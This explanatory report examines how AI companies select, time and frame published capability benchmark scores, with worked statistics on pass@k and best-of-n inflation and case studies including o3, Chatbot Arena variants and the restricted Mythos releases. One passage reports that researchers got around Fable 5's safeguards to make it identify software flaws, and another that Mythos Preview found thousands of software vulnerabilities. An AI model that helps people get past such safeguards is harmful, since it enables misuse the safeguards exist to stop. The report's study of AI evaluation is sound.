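# Selective disclosure of AI capability scores and proposals for regular reporting of internal results

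## How a capability score is produced and who sees it first

AI companies measure what their models can do by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A company has the scores weeks or longer before the public can use the model, and for the most part it alone decides which scores to publish, under what test conditions and when. Publishing some results and withholding others is called selective disclosure. It matters most for skills such as breaking into computer systems, writing software and doing AI research, where people outside the companies would like early notice of a jump in ability. Several proposals would have each company report its best internal results at fixed intervals, whether or not a product launch is near.

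### What a score measures

Companies publish most of their scores in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers very different benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out at a command line, in fields such as computational biology and physics simulation. FrontierSWE v2 has 34 very long engineering and research tasks, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on one of them. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved, though some benchmarks give partial credit.

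Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Two measures deal with this. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of solving a given task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that task:

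pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a benchmark has two tasks, and a model solves task A 90% of the time and task B 20% of the time, its pass@1 is the average, 55%. Given five attempts at each task, the model is almost certain to solve A at least once, and its chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The same model's pass@5 on the same tasks is therefore about 84%.

A reader cannot work out the 84% pass@5 from the 55% pass@1 alone, because a different model that solved each task 55% of the time would have the same pass@1 but a pass@5 of 98%. On real benchmarks, a model's success rate can vary greatly from task to task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks from scientific research, Anthropic found that a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time.

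Anthropic ran each problem of a physics benchmark 16 times and reported the mean pass@1. Averaging this way makes the score steadier without raising it, whereas counting a problem as solved if any of the 16 attempts succeeded would have raised it. The more informative measure depends on the use. Someone who wants one reliable answer cares about pass@1. For an attacker who can make a hundred attempts and see at once whether a break-in has worked, the relevant measure is closer to pass@100.

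### Why one model has many scores

Elicitation means everything testers do to get a model's best performance, including their choice of prompts, tools, computing budget and any extra tuning. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show how much scores can vary for the same model, since both have identical weights (the numbers set during training). Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them.

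Safeguards also complicate testing by outsiders. With the earlier Fable 5, flagged prompts sent through the API were refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that testers could count a refusal as a failure or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Testers made different choices, so their scores for "Fable 5" did not all measure the same thing.

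A larger computing budget usually raises a model's score. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium reasoning effort and 73.4% at maximum. But on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, its score peaked at medium effort and then fell, because at higher effort the model made more small edits to files outside the task, and any such edit counts as a failure under the grading rules. So the best score may not come from the run that uses the most computing, and a company has to try several settings to find it.

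A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and records its answers (many authors call it a scaffold). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the choice of harness often changes the score as much as the choice among leading models does. Their clearest case is SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under one standardized harness, a spread of 4.9 points. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, gained 9.5 points, rising from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

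*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, found that the harness had little effect on success. In its experiment, three models each ran under three harnesses on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The harness did affect token use. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens (short pieces of text) per solved task under one harness and 2.6 million under another. The two findings are compatible if competent general-purpose harnesses are nearly interchangeable while a poor one, or one tuned to a particular model, is not. The tuned case is the relevant one for company scores. In its Terminal-Bench 4.0 comparison, Anthropic ran its models in Claude Code and compared them with a public leaderboard's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run in OpenAI's tool, Codex. The 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and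 the 55.8% for Fable 5.1 are therefore results for a model and a harness together.

Testers sometimes change the benchmark too. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program did badly on the hidden tests, and it lifted the six-hour time limit. These changes are sensible and Anthropic describes them, but they make its 87.6% for Fable 5.1 not comparable with a score on the full set under the usual time limit.

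### From checkpoint to announcement

During training, engineers save copies of the model at intervals, called snapshots or checkpoints. They also keep variants, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which better shows what the model could do if misused. The first scores come from testing these copies, many of which are never released to customers, and only staff with access to the results see the scores. Most later testing also happens inside the company. For example, Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house.

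A promising model then goes to work. Internal deployment means using a model for the company's own purposes, such as coding and AI research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models which also have outside customers but still do sensitive work inside the company. They go by the task instead, and count any model that helps with AI research, generates training data or maintains core infrastructure. In what follows, an internal model is one that the company can use and the public cannot; a public model is one that outside customers can use. (Mythos 5.1, with its vetted customers, sits awkwardly between them.)

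At this stage, knowledge of a model's capabilities spreads from the people who read its scores to the people who use it every day. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that during prerelease testing the models had helped its engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Employees can learn a good deal about a model this way without seeing benchmark results.

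Selected outsiders see the scores next. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the AI research abilities of Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and ten business days of access to the model. Outside testers at this stage know far more than the public, but much of what they know comes from the company. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and ran only a small number of its own tests. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version.

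The public is the last to learn a model's results, and most of them come out on one day. The system card for Mythos 5.1 and METR's summary are both dated 1 September 2026. METR (2026) dates its observations of the next model, Mythos 5.2, to 23 September, when it believed the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and METR published its summary the same day. For 47 days, an outside evaluator had a view of the model that customers choosing a product and officials following the field could not read.

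Not every score reaches a system card, because a system card comes with a release and an unreleased model may never have one. In August 2026 Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported on an internal Anthropic model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release. The public knew of Model 2 because Anthropic had described it in a risk report, its periodic written assessment of the dangers of its models. A model can also become public by accident before its system card is published. On 26 March 2026 Fortune (2026) revealed the existence of Claude Mythos from a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store, and the system card for Claude Mythos Preview followed on 7 April.

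### Selective and false reports

A company decides which scores to publish, under what conditions to run the tests, and when to release the results. METR saw results on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 and other Anthropic models, while the capabilities chapter of the system card covers roughly 40. Other chapters add more, for instance on cybersecurity, and the two counts may not include the same kinds of test. The test conditions include whether the model has tools, whether safeguards are on, the level of effort, and whose harness the model runs in. Most scores come out on the day of the launch.

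Selective disclosure can mislead readers even when every published statement is true. Anthropic published Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for both Fable 5.1 (55.8%) and Mythos 5.1 (60.9%). If it had published only the Fable 5.1 score, that figure would still have been correct, but readers would have underestimated what the underlying model could do. A company looking for customers has reason to leave out weak results, while one that wants to hide a lead from its rivals has reason to leave out strong ones.

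A report is false if it misstates what happened in the test. Suppose a company gives its model five attempts at every task and counts the best one. Labeling the result pass@5 discloses the company's choice of a flattering measure, but labeling it pass@1 makes the report false.

A statement can be false in this sense without any intention to deceive, and the known examples at Anthropic look like ordinary mistakes. Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it described a grading change that the runs behind the published scores did not yet include. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 replaced a limit of one million tokens with an unlimited budget. These test conditions differ greatly, and readers had the wrong one for six days.

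An auditor can expose a false score by repeating the test as the company described it, but detecting selective disclosure requires knowing which other tests the company ran, because the scores it did publish will be correct. An unflattering score is some evidence that a company is not hiding results, but it is not proof. On FrontierCode, for example, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored slightly below its predecessor. Anthropic had found that an instruction to be brief reduced the stray edits, but it still published the scores from the unmodified test.

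### The position in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to unnamed sources in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November. The article draws on more than two dozen people, but they give no benchmark scores that would show the size of the gap. Some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with an unreleased research version of Claude, settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. The report came out two weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2, so that release had not closed the gap.

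No general rule requires either company to publish the scores of such models. California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice both touch on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information about it a company must disclose or make public.

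## How companies choose which scores to publish

A company that wants its model to look strong can leave out benchmarks, change the tasks or the harness, give its own model more attempts than a rival's, or test many versions in private and publish only the best score. There are documented cases of all four. In several, the company disclosed what it had done, though often in a footnote or appendix that few readers would see.

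### Choosing the benchmarks

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that 11 developers named 231 different benchmarks when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 39% appeared for only one model. The most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. Someone comparing two new models from their announcements may therefore find few benchmarks in common.

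Some developers also create the benchmarks they report. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on one of its own models. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but developers presented it as a programming test in only 54% of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under "reasoning", and xAI once listed it under "cost-efficient intelligence".

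These figures show that developers differ in which scores they publish, but not that they hide bad results. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and some tests don't apply to them, such as a mathematics test for a video generator. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, which may well contain some of the missing scores. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper proposing a lightweight daily test of language models, argues that providers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and withhold weaker results. That is plausible, but confirming it would require the unpublished scores. The list of results that Anthropic gave METR suggests that the unpublished share can be large, but not that those scores were worse.

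A developer can also stop reporting a benchmark that it has used for years. OpenAI did so in February 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects that it had curated in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. Second, OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions from memory.

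Later scores fit this account. The reviewers had judged the flawed problems, about 82 or 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Yet by September 2026 the best result in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent leaderboard, was 97%. A model with that score must have passed most of the 82, which would be easier if it had seen the answers in training. The reviewers may also have underestimated how well a stronger model could guess what a test required. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because of saturation, meaning the best models score too near the maximum for it to distinguish them.

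OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Readers can dispute reasons like these because OpenAI published them, but they can't do so when a developer leaves a benchmark out of its next announcement without explanation.

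### Choosing the tasks and the harness

While SWE-bench Verified was in use, developers ran different versions of it under the same name. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems when it tested GPT-4.1, because their solutions would not run on its infrastructure. It reported 54.6%, and added that the score would be 52.1% if the missing problems counted as failures. It again left out 23 problems for GPT-5 and reported 74.9%, which the same adjustment would lower to about 71.5%. The adjusted score is a lower bound, since GPT-5 would presumably have solved some of the missing problems.

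Such exclusions were fairly common, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research organization Epoch AI explains its own tests. Anthropic used 489 of the 500 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI used 484. Anthropic also changed how it ran the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a planning tool, the Claude 4 models ran without it and with reasoning off, and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with reasoning on. Each choice is defensible, but a chart that connects these scores mixes improvements in the models with changes to the test.

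On SWE-bench Verified, too, the setup can change a score more than a new generation of model does. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a blog post from a vendor of coding tools, lists three scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's main figure was 77.2%. The model scored 82.0% with parallel computing, where it makes several attempts and the system submits one, and 69.8% in Vals AI's standardized harness. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 12.2 points, about twice the 5.8 points by which GPT-5 improved on o3 in OpenAI's tests.

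In a post on an earlier model, Anthropic acknowledged how much the harness affects a model's score. But when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it put the score in a bar chart and the details of the harness in an appendix, and people mostly repeat the score from the chart.

### Choosing the terms of a comparison

Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 is the best-known case of a company giving its own model more attempts than a rival's. Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. For Gemini, Google sampled 32 answers to each question and took the majority answer when enough agreed. GPT-4's score was based on one answer per question, given after five worked examples.

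Google's technical report also compared the two models using the same method for each. Gemini led 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 samples each, but GPT-4 led 86.4% to 83.7% with a single answer each. Readers could not tell from the headline comparison that the leader depended on the method. Majority voting is a legitimate way to use a model, since it does not require knowing the right answer in advance, but it takes about 32 times as much computing and also improves GPT-4's score.

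A developer can get a similar effect by testing a rival's system with less effort than it puts into its own. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) collects examples from academic research. McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved a class of equations faster than standard numerical methods, and found that 60 of them understated how well the standard methods perform. Another team rechecked papers on reinforcement learning and could not reproduce the gains because the "before" scores in those papers were too low. These academic examples show how easily papers with weak baselines get published, but not how often AI companies use such baselines.

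### Publishing the best of many private tests

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its organizers (LMArena, now called Arena) turn the votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their direct contests. Companies may also enter unreleased models under false names to see how they do.

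In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used this option by analyzing about 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. To find the private entries, they also collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, one from Reka, a small startup, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the separate image leaderboard. Providers saw the score of each of their variants, but the public saw only the scores of released models.

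The researchers then tried the method themselves. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the organizers they were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper.

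Private testing gives companies data as well as scores. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this test has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

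Meta did more than choose among variants. The Llama 4 Maverick model it first placed on the leaderboard was not the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organizers described the listed version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had almost no part in the project, so the organizers' statement is stronger evidence. OpenAI's first score for o3 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, also came from a different version from the one customers later received.

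Developers may publish their best results without meaning to mislead anyone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can compare their meanings. It tried many reasonable prompts on each model and found that most of the scores developers had published were above the median of its results. A developer who tries several prompts while building a model, then reports the score from the one that worked best, will produce this pattern.

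### What picking the best is worth

Suppose a company tests n equally good variants. Each measured score equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The best measured score will on average exceed the true score by s × m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

To find m(n), let Φ(x) be the probability that one draw falls below x, and φ(x) the corresponding density. The largest of n draws falls below x only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(x)^n. Differentiating this gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is:

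m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

If s is 2 percentage points, the values are as follows.

| Variants tested | m(n) | Average excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

A company that tests ten equally good variants and publishes the best score will overstate the true score by about 3.1 points on average. Testing fifty variants instead of ten adds only 1.4 points more. Errors that all the variants share, such as those that arise when a benchmark's questions happen to suit the whole family, do not add to this overstatement.

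In practice, variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores have standard deviation t, the best measured score exceeds the average variant's true score by m(n) × √(t² + s²), and a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of that gain is real. With ten variants and both t and s at 2 points, the top-scoring variant appears about 4.4 points better than the average variant but is actually about 2.2 points better. Customers benefit from those 2.2 points if the company releases the variant it tested.

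### The organizers' reply and later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* mainly disputes the size of the effect. In a summary, Singh and colleagues had put the simulated gain from testing ten variants at roughly 100 points. LMArena answered that this number depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen that spread arbitrarily. The formula supports LMArena. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, but elsewhere Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which requires only about 27. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation, because testing more variants would not lower the expected maximum.

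LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. The 11-point gain corresponds to an s of about 5 points.

LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. This is correct but does not answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 20 points by chance. The gain was therefore probably well below 100 points, but still large enough to move a model past several competitors.

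The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favored a few large companies. LMArena replies that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that every provider could use them, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere since January 2025. Even if every provider had known the rules, those with more variants would have had more chances of a lucky score.

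LMArena has since changed its rules. In a policy dated 27 May 2025, it promised to mark the score of any company that had tested more than ten models in parallel as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. By 30 April 2026, the ten-model threshold was gone. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* keeps the score of any privately tested model "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive, but no longer gives a number. It also addresses what happened with Llama 4 Maverick by requiring a company that offers a model on Arena shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

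New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because the winner's lucky errors do not repeat. But if the old votes still count, the effect of luck shrinks only gradually. With 3,000 votes from the private test and 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of it remains.

Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger changes: a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Arena has adopted neither. Companies can still test as many variants as Arena has room for and receive the results privately. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules. Publishing every score would be more effective than limiting variants, because a company with three equally good variants still gains 0.85 × s by picking the best, whereas readers who can see all the scores can correct for that choice themselves.

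### What independent re-tests can find

If companies often inflated their scores, independent testers should get lower ones. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. It compared the published score with its own measurement for one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference |
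|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. This is good evidence against invented scores and large inflation on this benchmark.

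This comparison is weaker evidence against small inflation. Epoch AI's standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a single published score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the test to detect it. The average gain of 3.1 points from picking the best of ten would usually go undetected. Pooling the models makes the test slightly more sensitive. Excluding Mistral, whose figure did not come from the company, six of the seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. The standard error of that average is about 1 point, so the difference could be due to chance or to a modest bias of up to about 3 points.

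GPQA Diamond is also easy to reproduce, since the model only has to answer questions and needs no elaborate harness. Agreement is worse on coding, where Vals AI's score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified was 7.4 points below Anthropic's. Agreement can also be poor on question-and-answer tests. *GardenBench* cites a 2023 outside test that gave a Gemini model 65.2% on MMLU, against 71.8% in Google's paper. Such gaps can come from honest differences in setup, but because of them, Epoch AI's result does not extend to benchmarks in general.

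Even a perfect match would not show what companies had omitted, because such a comparison includes only available scores. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Mistral therefore looks much like the other companies in the table, even though it was the only one that left the benchmark out. Llama 4 Maverick also passes, although Meta had used a different model for its Arena score.

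Outsiders can fill some of the gaps in a public model's published scores by running other benchmarks themselves. They cannot test an internal model, so they would need the company to commit to a list of benchmarks in advance, or an auditor who can read the company's test records.

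## When companies announce results from unreleased models

Companies sometimes publish a result months before anyone outside can use the model that produced it, and sometimes use a powerful new model internally for weeks without disclosing it. When a company announces a result early, outsiders cannot verify much of it, and the model eventually released may differ from the one tested.

### OpenAI's o3

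On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI had assembled with more than 60 mathematicians. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Safety researchers could apply for early access, but customers had to wait until 16 April 2025, 117 days after the announcement.

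Epoch AI published its own test of the public model two days later, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*. This time o3 solved only about 10% of the problems.

OpenAI's higher figure was a real result. At the announcement, its research chief, Mark Chen, attributed the figure to "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. This means the model used a great deal of computing on each problem. Gizmo Tech Guru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's.

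Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI's result may have come from an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. If the later set contained the earlier one, the change in problems cannot explain the whole gap between the two scores. The public o3 solved 10% of the 290 problems, which is 29. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, it would have solved only 16% of that set.

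The model itself had also changed. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested a preview of o3 in December and confirmed scores of 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* says OpenAI later confirmed that the public o3 was a different model. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, ARC Prize described the public model as tuned for chat and product use, and said every version on sale used less computing than the one it had tested. The December scores were therefore good evidence of what OpenAI could achieve with a large computing budget, but a poor guide to the product. The public o3 still ranked first of the 107 models in Epoch AI's general capability index on release.

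OpenAI had also helped pay for FrontierMath, and its contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing this until the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Readers who had thought FrontierMath was fully independent learned about the funding only on the day of the record. The funding does not show that the score was inflated.

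The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that even an accurate FrontierMath score is hard to interpret. The problems are secret, so readers can't tell whether a model did deep mathematics or solved the problems that happened to be easy for an AI. The only remedy the essay offers is to try a few problems on the model once it is released, which for o3 was almost four months after the results were announced.

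### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems. Its 35 points out of 42 were just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the proofs, which three former medalists had graded for the company. It said it did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months.

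Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model. The contest's own coordinators had graded the answers. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, said it had waited because the organizers had asked AI labs not to announce results until official graders had checked them and the students had had time to enjoy their success.

Google released a version of Deep Think to subscribers on 1 August, 11 days after the announcement. It was faster than the contest model but weaker, reaching bronze-medal level in Google's own tests, so customers again received less than the announced result suggested. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians. The olympiad results were easier to check than o3's FrontierMath score because anyone could read the problems and the proofs, but readers could not tell from the proofs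 how much computing the models had used.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026. Early signs in training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before allowing wide internal use. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic's risk report from the same month discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

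The public learned of Mythos 30 days later from the leaked draft blog post. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The leak forced that confirmation but probably did not cause the full announcement 12 days later, since the draft already included a publication date and a plan to give cyber defenders access first.

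On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic published benchmark scores, a system card of more than 240 pages and an account of what the model had done. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic had a practical reason to present such finds alongside its scores because, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, no public benchmark for writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, was then hard enough to measure what the model could do.

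Anthropic withheld the details of many flaws until the developers could fix them. It published cryptographic hashes instead, which are short codes computed from the text of each description. Nobody can practically recover the text from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company wrote the same description in April.

Anthropic also withheld the model from the general public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic said it did not plan a general release because attackers could use the same skills as defenders. It added in the system card that its scaling policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require this decision.

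The leaked draft gave another reason, that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. The two reasons are compatible. The system card says the decision was "largely" due to the cyber capabilities, which doesn't rule out other reasons, and a company gives up less revenue by restricting a model that few customers could afford. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

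Restricted access made the published scores harder to interpret. Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's public GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the disagreement to two versions of the model. Some outside tests had used an early checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger version. Epoch AI found that the stronger version was much better at writing exploits than earlier models, but was less sure that it had improved as much at finding security flaws.

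### Who could use Mythos after April

Access widened over the following months, apart from one abrupt reversal.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organizations can use Mythos Preview for defensive work |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the program to about 150 more organizations |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, with safeguards; existing partners can move to Mythos 5 |
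| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users |
| 26 June | The US government approves renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to Mythos 5.1 and other models |
| 9 November | The public gets Fable 5.2, and vetted organizations get Mythos 5.2 |

The public got a model of this class 63 days after the announcement and 105 days after internal use began, though it was a successor with safeguards rather than Mythos Preview itself.

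A week before that release, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge. By 9 June it considered its safeguards strong enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* suggests that the company achieved this by giving up some precision. It set the safeguards to catch many harmless requests, and it passed most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model.

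The suspension began three days later. The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. It responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The company found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

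By November the restricted model had also become much cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview. If cost was part of the reason for holding back the first model, that reason is now much weaker.

### Proofs and a restricted debut in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, outsiders learned about some unreleased models mainly from the mathematics they produced, namely Anthropic's Riemann proof and OpenAI's hundreds of solutions. Readers could not see the models or their general benchmark scores. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, described a debate inside both companies about whether to keep future leading models internal permanently.

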